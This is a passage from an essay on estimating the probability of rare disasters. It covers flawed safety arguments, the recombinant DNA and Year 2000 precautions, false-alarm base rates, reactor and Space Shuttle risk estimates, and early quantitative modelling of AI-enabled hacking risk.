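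The formula follows from probability theory, so the dispute is about which numbers to use. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts make mistakes. Journals in one medical database had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be 0.1–1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, over a million times their limit on the yearly risk.

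Breaking the argument into parts can make the estimate less arbitrary. The argument is sound only if the theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate and the calculation is correct, so P(A) is at most the probability of the weakest part. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps keep it warm. Castle Bravo's designers used an inadequate model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

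It is much harder to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of this probability for the LHC, so they calculated how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would tolerate a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

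That seems too pessimistic. If a safety argument fails, people are left with whatever they had reason to believe without it, and a strangelet disaster would still require all four unlikely conditions. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of disaster given a flaw would be one in 10,000, well within the limit. At 1% each, it would be one in 100 million. These percentages are guesses, and one mistake about strange matter could affect several conditions at once, but the calculations show how much the answer depends on a number nobody can measure.

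The two unknown numbers also depend on what counts as a flaw. Flaws are common but nearly all harmless if every small slip counts, and rarer but more serious if only mistakes that could hide a real danger count. We therefore can't simply put a hospital's error rate into the formula alongside a high guess at how dangerous a flaw would be. Critics in the collider debate found real flaws in the safety arguments, but none of them revealed a danger, whereas the flaw at Castle Bravo killed someone.

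One objection to the formula is that it could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still makes the overall risk about one in ten million.

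The correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are much larger. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would barely change an estimate of 10%, but arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed than arguments about nitrogen. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10% and has an even chance of being flawed. If the risk is 2% when the argument is flawed, the overall figure falls to 6%. If it is 20%, the overall figure rises to 15%.

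## Recombinant DNA and the Year 2000 bug: precautions followed by no disaster

When people take precautions against a disaster and it does not happen, either the fear was a false alarm and nothing would have happened anyway, or the precautions prevented the harm. The outcome is the same in both cases, so it reveals very little about which is true. Suppose someone initially thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or a false alarm, and that the precautions would stop a real danger 95% of the time. When no disaster follows, the probability of a false alarm rises only from 50% to 51%.

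Evidence about what happens without the precautions is far more useful. Suppose another group took none, and a real danger would have had an 80% chance of harming it. If that group also escaped harm, the probability that the alarm was false rises to 84%.

Physicists could settle by calculation whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but biologists in the 1970s had no theory that could predict whether a bacterium with a foreign gene would be dangerous. They started with strict rules, tested the danger in animals and loosened the rules in stages. For the Year 2000 bug, the best evidence about the danger comes from countries and organisations that hardly prepared.

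### The fear of escaped genes

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Talbot describes the usual method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Scientists take a small loop of DNA out of a bacterium, cut it open with an enzyme and mix it with similarly cut DNA from another species. Some loops close up with a foreign piece inside. Scientists put these loops back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece whenever they divide. The foreign piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

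The alarm began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning in 1971. His group wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). His student Janet Mertz was interested in copying the virus's DNA inside bacteria, and the obvious choice was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. After Mertz described the plans on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack feared that bacteria might carry its genes into people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Mertz abandoned her experiment.

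For a disaster to happen, a modified bacterium had to escape and survive outside the laboratory, the foreign gene had to make it harmful, and the bacterium had to spread. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was.

### Rules based on guesses

In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume, with safeguards.

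The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that the strictness of the safeguards should match the estimated risk, though it said the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". For example, it called for stricter safeguards for DNA from warm-blooded animals than for DNA from cold-blooded ones, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. It described some experiments as too dangerous to do with existing methods, including any that used genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. But it also said that the rules would be revised as scientists learned more, and that many of the dangers might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

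The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976, which were compulsory for the institutions it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists handled everything through gloves built into airtight cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The higher levels used deliberately weakened versions of K-12 that would probably die if they escaped, for instance because they needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and could not tolerate sunlight or bile.

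Some critics doubted that laboratories would follow the rules. In The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976), a Harvard biologist points out that every level of containment required insect control, yet the university's 50-year-old biology building was full of ants that nobody could get rid of. This was a good objection to the guidelines, and it also affects how we interpret the later absence of harm. If physical containment was leaky and still nothing happened, the precautions deserve less credit and it is more likely that the alarm was false. Biological containment, however, would have worked despite the ants.

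### How the evidence loosened the rules

In June 1977, experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. They relied on judgement, but scientists knew this bacterium unusually well. Researchers had grown K-12 from a patient's sample in the 1920s, and laboratories around the world had used it since.

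NIH scientists also tested the danger directly, with a mouse virus called polyoma. As a baseline, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) measured how infectious the virus's DNA was by itself. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a mouse, but mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least about 1,000 times as much, did not become infected. So infection looked unlikely even if bacteria died in the gut and released viral DNA there.

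In related experiments, the group put polyoma DNA into K-12 and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. The scientists had made the test demanding by choosing a virus that infects mice easily and giving the animals far more exposure than a laboratory accident would. If K-12 did not pass on an infection under those conditions, it was unlikely to do so by accident. But the experiments covered only one virus, so they could not rule out every dangerous combination.

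The rules changed slowly. NIH published a first draft of revised guidelines in September 1977, held hearings, published another draft in July 1978 and issued the final version that December, a few months before the polyoma studies appeared. The new version lowered containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least dangerous. According to the introduction to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli*, the new version greatly eased the requirements for K-12, the bacterium that most researchers used. It also set up a procedure for further changes, and NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 NIH had exempted many more experiments, lowered containment again and reduced the number that needed advance approval.

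These revisions also tested whether containment had been preventing accidents. If it had, accidents should have become more common as NIH relaxed the rules. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists had made millions of modified bacterial strains in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard. The first few years of that record are weak evidence because the strictest rules applied then, but the later years are much more informative.

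The original fear was therefore almost certainly a false alarm for ordinary experiments with K-12. We can't conclude the same about experiments with toxin genes or highly dangerous microbes, because scientists put those off or did them under strict containment, so there is no record of what would have happened without precautions.

### Was the pause a mistake?

In March 1977, Berg told a television interviewer that his decision to speak out had been right "in that time and place", as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* reports. This was three months before the Falmouth meeting, when experts had not yet dismissed the danger. Others changed sides, including James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. He had signed the 1974 letter but later called critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents", according to Time's *Doomsday*.

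Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, describes about five years of bitter argument after Asilomar. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA, looked into them. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with a few additions.

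Berg seems right about the pause. It lasted about seven months, and in 1974 nobody could put a limit on the danger. A precaution can be sensible at the time even if the danger later turns out not to exist. It is harder to defend keeping strict rules for K-12 for another 18 months after the experts at Falmouth agreed it was harmless, although much of that time was spent on public consultation.

Critics also say that Asilomar considered too narrow a set of dangers. Its summary statement discusses accidents, but not biological weapons or whether people should alter human genes. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, worried about the power that biologists were acquiring over evolution. The public also had little say at first. NIH's original advisory committee had 14 members, all scientists. It added two outsiders in 1976, and in 1978 NIH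 expanded it to 25 members and reserved at least six places for people who knew about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

The later evidence does not resolve these critics' objection, because feeding bacteria to mice can show whether an accident would be dangerous but not what someone might do with the technique on purpose.

### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often saved computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In the year 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtraction would work out the age of someone born in 1960 as 00 − 60, and get −60 instead of 40. Depending on the program, the result might be a nonsensical date on a letter, a missing pension payment or a crash.

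In the late 1990s many people expected these faults to cause widespread computer failures and serious economic damage, and some expected society to collapse. The most frightening predictions involved chips built into equipment such as lifts and air navigation systems, because nobody could repair most of these chips without scrapping the equipment. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said just after the date change that experts had convinced him two years earlier that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody did any more work. Because people then did a great deal more work, the lack of a disaster could not prove this conditional forecast wrong.

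The Australian economist John Quiggin was one of the few who predicted in 1999 that very little would happen. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites an official estimate that Australia spent A$12 billion on the problem, and puts worldwide spending at up to US$500 billion without giving a source. Both figures are uncertain. Quiggin suspects that the Australian one is too high, because the federal government prepared more systematically than most organisations and its whole programme cost only A$544 million. Nobody in government seriously compared the costs with the benefits afterwards, and Australia's final report was 17 pages long.

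### Those who did little

Quiggin's main evidence is that places that prepared little had hardly any trouble. Italy's official committee on the bug did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the United States and Australia planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some countries. Eastern Europe and many poorer countries did almost nothing. None of these places had serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems.

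The US government's final report offered two explanations. The first was that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin replies that this might be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. If anything, countries with older computers should have suffered more, because old programs were the most likely to use two-digit dates.

The second explanation was that these countries benefited from work done elsewhere. Quiggin objects that this conflicts with the original warnings that people had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. He adds that if countries could rely on others' work, Australia should have done so too. Both replies are fair but incomplete, because when a software company corrected a widely used program, customers in Milan could install the same new version as customers in New York. The comparison with Italy therefore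 shows that Australia could have spent much less, but not that the world could have managed without any repairs. Italy had also worked on its most critical systems, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened if those had gone unrepaired.

Quiggin also argues that the evidence from 1999 should have reassured people. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen that year, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system during 1999, he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That conclusion is a little too strong. Even if three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there was a 5% chance of seeing none, and by Gartner's ratio five or six would still be expected in 2000. Repairs already made also helped to keep the 1999 figure low. Still, the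 lack of reported failures was good evidence against a general collapse, because many poorly prepared organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without trouble.

### Faults that were real

Some systems did fail. The early reports were mostly of trivial faults, such as a bus ticket machine in Australia or New Zealand that printed the wrong date and a Slovenian magazine with the wrong publication date. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had problems with the bug. The public heard about almost none of these problems, which companies had usually fixed before anyone else noticed.

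Quiggin takes this as support for "fix on failure", the policy of waiting for something to break and then repairing it. Whether to wait or check in advance depends on how much damage a failure would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a system costs $10,000 and an unchecked system has a 5% chance of failing. If a failure would cost $50,000, waiting costs $2,500 on average and is the better choice. If a failure would cost $1 million, waiting costs $50,000 on average, so checking is much better.

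Waiting also works only if people notice the failure. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date change and sent more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The system kept running, so nobody noticed the error for months.

Programmers who worked on large systems remember finding serious faults. In the comments on *Y2K*, which Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event, one programmer says his team found problems in software for laboratories that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil, so a breakdown of even a few days could have done harm. Another worked on a similar project and found nothing himself, but suspects that Australia's welfare payments would have failed without the repairs. These accounts rely on memory, and people tend to think their own work was necessary.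 But the faults are easy to believe, because anyone who reads the code can see what it would do with a date in 2000. Quiggin agrees that repairs were right for critical systems that needed accurate dates, but objects that the same effort went into checking fax machines and microwave ovens.

The evidence therefore favours different explanations for different kinds of system:

| Kind of system | More likely explanation | Main evidence |
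|---|---|---|
| Large payment, hospital and financial systems that relied on dates | Prevented harm | Programmers found faults before the deadline |
| Widely used commercial software | Partly prevented harm | One correction could protect users everywhere |
| Small firms' and schools' own systems | Mostly false alarm | Few problems among those that did nothing |
| Chips in lifts, ovens and other equipment | False alarm | No wave of failures, even where nobody had checked |

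The people in charge had little reason to make these distinctions. A manager who recommended waiting might save some money but would be blamed, perhaps in court, if anything failed, while one who recommended checking everything could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. The Canberra Times article *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury was calmer before the date change and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers.

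### How common are false alarms?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. They collected 88 cases by searching books, articles and websites for claims that governments had overreacted to an environmental or health risk, and by interviewing experts.

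Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have taken action to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67–95%, that the risk did not exist. Their verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
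| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution involved a trade-off with another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. A new flu virus that resembled the deadly strain of 1918 infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Since about 160 million Americans remained unvaccinated, the vaccine cannot explain why there was no epidemic.

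An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus returned, a form of fix on failure. The director of the government's disease control centre thought it would then take too long to distribute. Hansen and Tickner are not sure that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

The other three cases were a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, restrictions on using radiation to kill germs in food, and warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people.

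Four out of 88 is about 5%, but the figure depends heavily on how false alarms are defined. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism does not count because it is among the 11 cases where regulators never acted, even though large studies found no link and many parents refused the vaccine. Of the 32 cases in which Hansen and Tickner judged the risk either real or false, 12.5% were false alarms. If every unsettled case also proved harmless, the share would be 36 out of 88, or 41%. Those cases may stay unsettled for a long time, because it is very hard to prove that something never causes harm.

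In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the same review for being too quick to call risks real. He objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical links as proven causes. He argued that a risk that does not exist could count as real by such standards, which might be why the review found so few false alarms.

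Hansen and Tickner support precaution and conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They also suggest that some industries deliberately spread doubt about real dangers. Their views may have influenced how they classified borderline cases, and they acknowledge that other researchers might classify some differently. But they published the full list with a verdict on each case, so anyone can check it.

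Even if every verdict were correct, the review would not provide a base rate for new fears. Its 88 cases include only fears that someone called an overreaction, and most came from a few books by critics of regulation. The list leaves out real dangers that nobody disputed, and including them would lower the share of false alarms. It also leaves out fears that faded without attracting a critic, and including those would raise it. Most of the cases concern chemicals, food and medicine. Neither recombinant DNA nor the Year 2000 bug is on the list, although edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency had named the bug as a possible case for future study after its first search for false alarms found no strong examples.

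## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: numerical estimates of rare disasters

US government agencies estimated the probability of a nuclear meltdown and of losing a Space Shuttle before either had happened in service. Both then happened, so we can compare the estimates with the record. The meltdown estimate came from three years of calculation, while Shuttle managers did very little calculation for theirs.

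### How to calculate the chance of something that has never happened

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to break a rare disaster down into smaller failures that happen often enough for them to count. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forward, branching wherever a safety system could either work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backward to its possible causes. If a failure requires two independent causes, their probabilities multiply. If either cause is enough, their probabilities roughly add when they are small.

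Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Either of two emergency pumps could then cool the fuel, but each fails to start one time in 100. Both fail one time in 10,000, so a burst pipe melts the fuel about once in 10 million years. If the building around the reactor fails to contain the radioactivity in one meltdown in ten, a large release happens about once in 100 million years.

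This multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose that a fault in their shared power cable causes one in ten of each pump's failures. The cable then disables both pumps one time in 1,000, which makes a melt about 11 times as likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before. Adding a third pump on the same cable would hardly help, because the same fault would disable it too.

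### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 a US government study found that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure. In 1972 the commission started a proper calculation under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sixty people worked on it, and it cost about $4 million. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

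Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor had about a one-in-20,000 chance each year of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. They gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, or a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. The central figure implied a one-in-200 chance each year of a melt somewhere among the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980.

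They thought that most melts would kill nobody. They put the yearly chance that any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million, the same as for a meteorite. The study's summary also compared the average person's yearly chance of dying from various causes:

| Cause | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
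| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The first three figures in the table come from counting deaths and the last from multiplying estimates, but the table does not show this difference. The summary's charts of deaths also left out cancers that would appear years after an accident. The NRC has since acknowledged that the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

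### The 1978 review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the one-in-20,000 estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range was too narrow. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

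The study had errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team made some cautious assumptions and gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. But the team had few failure records for many components. It also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100, some of which lacked safety features those two had.

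The worst problem was how the study handled failures with a shared cause. One calculation estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core, would all fail together. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, all three would fail together one time in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 came from something that disabled all three, the chance would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". A later estimate for failure of the whole shutdown system was only four to five times higher than the study's, so the procedure affected the final answer less than one might expect.

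Seven months before the study came out, a fire damaged the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a real example of a shared cause. The plant's builders had broken rules about keeping the cables of backup systems apart, and the fire disabled several systems that should have been independent. The staff saved the reactor by improvising. Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

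The team added an analysis of the fire to the final report, estimating a one in 300 chance that the fire would have melted the core. Part of the calculation treated the failure of four valves after five and a half hours as a random event that had a 63% chance of happening sooner. The valves had actually failed because they ran out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

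An error range that is too narrow also makes the average risk look too low. The one-in-20,000 figure was a median, and a rate 20 times higher than the median raises the average far more than a rate 20 times lower reduces it. Given the distribution shape the team assumed, a 90% range of a factor of five either way makes the average about 1.6 times the median, or one in 12,000. If the range should have been a factor of 20, the average is about one in 3,800, with the same median.

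The study's defenders did not dispute this criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

### Withdrawal, then Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a new policy statement. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to use the study's method, fault trees and event trees, more widely wherever the data were good enough.

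Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, as Rasmussen's team had expected for most melts.

US reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then. At a rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt that soon was 2%. At one in 4,000, the top of the team's range, it was 10%. The accident was therefore about five times as likely at the higher rate, which is evidence for that rate but does not prove the lower one wrong.

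The accident also showed that the study had been more useful than its headline number. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down). Three Mile Island combined all three. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these dangers enough attention in its research and regulation.

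### The worldwide record

By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The rate of core damage over that time depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Events | Approximate reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Damaged cores in those accidents, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
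| Damaged cores in light-water reactors, the type Rasmussen studied, which excludes Chernobyl | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| All five cores, plus four partial melts in early reactors in the US, Switzerland and France | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

These rates are three to nine times higher than Rasmussen's central estimate, and most are near or above the top of his range. If one in 20,000 had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about 8%.

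But Rasmussen's team estimated the risk for American reactors of the 1970s. The United States has had one major accident in roughly 4,500 reactor-years, and there was about a 20% chance of that even if the risk was one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The record is therefore stronger evidence against the team's narrow error range, and against applying its estimate to other reactors, than against the central estimate for American plants.

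Counting Fukushima as three events also treats the reactors as independent, although a single tsunami cut off power to all of them. Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among eight shared causes of failure that they wanted the NRC to guard against directly, because they doubted anyone could calculate all the ways such events might disable a plant.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

When the first Space Shuttle flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, asked how likely people at NASA had thought it was.

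Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates of main engine failure also varied widely. Managers again gave one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers one in 300, and an outside consultant one or two in 100.

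A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was reasonable for rockets whose early design faults had been fixed, and that special care might bring it slightly below one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the Shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it did carry one. Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

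Officials also misread warnings from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because it is not behaving as its designers expected.

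### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight, and managers had treated the 24 safe flights before it as evidence of safety. Bayesian updating shows how weak that evidence was. If the engineers' estimate of one loss in 100 flights was right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was right, it was almost 100%. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.27. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate, so it favoured that estimate by a factor of 1,000.

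Suppose someone had begun by giving the managers' figure a 99% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 1%. Their confidence in the managers' figure would have risen to 99.2% after 24 safe flights, then fallen to 11% after the Challenger disaster.

The damaged seals could have changed that person's mind before anyone died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Shuttle with a one-in-100 risk had an 80% chance of showing such damage during its first 24 flights, and one with a one-in-100,000 risk had a 5% chance. The damage would then favour the engineers' estimate by a factor of 16, far outweighing the evidence from the 24 safe landings.

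The rule of three is a quick way to see how much a perfect record can prove. If each trial has a chance p of disaster, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, so n trials without a disaster leave any rate up to about 3/n plausible:

| Record without a disaster | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 24 Shuttle flights | 1 in 8 |
| 300 reactor-years, the US record in 1978 | 1 in 100 |
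| 60,000 reactor-years | 1 in 20,000 |
| 300,000 Shuttle flights | 1 in 100,000 |

The rule assumes that trials are independent and all carry the same risk. It gives an upper limit, not a best estimate, and other evidence may justify a much lower figure. But neither NASA's managers nor Rasmussen's team could have established their numbers from safe operation alone.

NASA later concluded that even the engineers had been too optimistic. collectSPACE reports that an internal study put the chance of disaster at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. At those odds, the first 24 flights had a 7% chance of all returning safely, so either NASA was lucky or the new estimate is somewhat too high. Hindsight may have raised the estimate, because the analysts already knew what had destroyed two Shuttles. But the flight record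 does not rule it out, since the same odds give a 25% chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in the first 25 flights.

The second loss was Columbia in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk had been one in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles would have been 39%. At one in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The Shuttle's overall rate of one loss in 68 flights is not a good estimate for any particular flight, because the risk changed over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after the disasters made those causes obvious. In all, the risk fell almost tenfold, which suggests a final risk of around one in 90.

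### Finding weak points

Fault trees have been better at finding weak points than at giving an overall probability. Rasmussen's team found that a valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. Finding the problem did not depend on the one-in-20,000 figure. If every probability in a fault tree is five times too low, the total is wrong, but engineers may still be able to tell which part to repair first.

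The estimates are most reliable for familiar parts. Thousands of similar pumps and valves have run for years, so engineers can count how often they fail. Where records are thin, experienced people can sometimes judge the odds well, and Lewis and colleagues gave betting on horse races as an example. They were much more worried about guesses about events nobody had any experience with, such as a reactor's steel pressure vessel bursting.

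New designs are also likely to have faults that nobody has put in the tree, which is a form of model error. Cross and Vesely write in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed on early flights significantly more often than such analysis predicted. The analysis usually describes a mature rocket, after tests and early flights have exposed many of the faults.

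### Applying the method to AI

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has begun to build similar models for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on the engineering literature about calculating risk, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to hacking.

The researchers choose a set of attack scenarios, divide each attack into stages using a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and estimate how much harm it would do without AI. They then estimate how AI changes the factors that determine the harm, based on its scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Some of these estimates come from people and others from language models. The researchers combine them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and draw random values from it many times to get a range of possible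 results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $25 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 15 attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $60 million, or 2.4 times as much. That ratio would be the same if there were 500 groups or if each successful attack did $10 million of damage. An estimate of how much AI multiplies the harm can therefore be more accurate than an estimate of the total harm, just as a fault tree can rank weak points correctly while getting the overall risk wrong.

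Hacking is a sensible place to start because attacks are common enough to provide some records. The weakest part of the calculation is converting a benchmark score into a real-world success rate, which depends mostly on judgement. Virologists were badly wrong about a similar step when they predicted how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory.

Errors in these estimates are also likely to share a cause. Someone who underestimates a new model's skill at one stage of an attack will probably underestimate it at the others, so the errors multiply instead of cancelling out. Hackers, unlike faulty machine parts, can also switch to another route when defenders block one.

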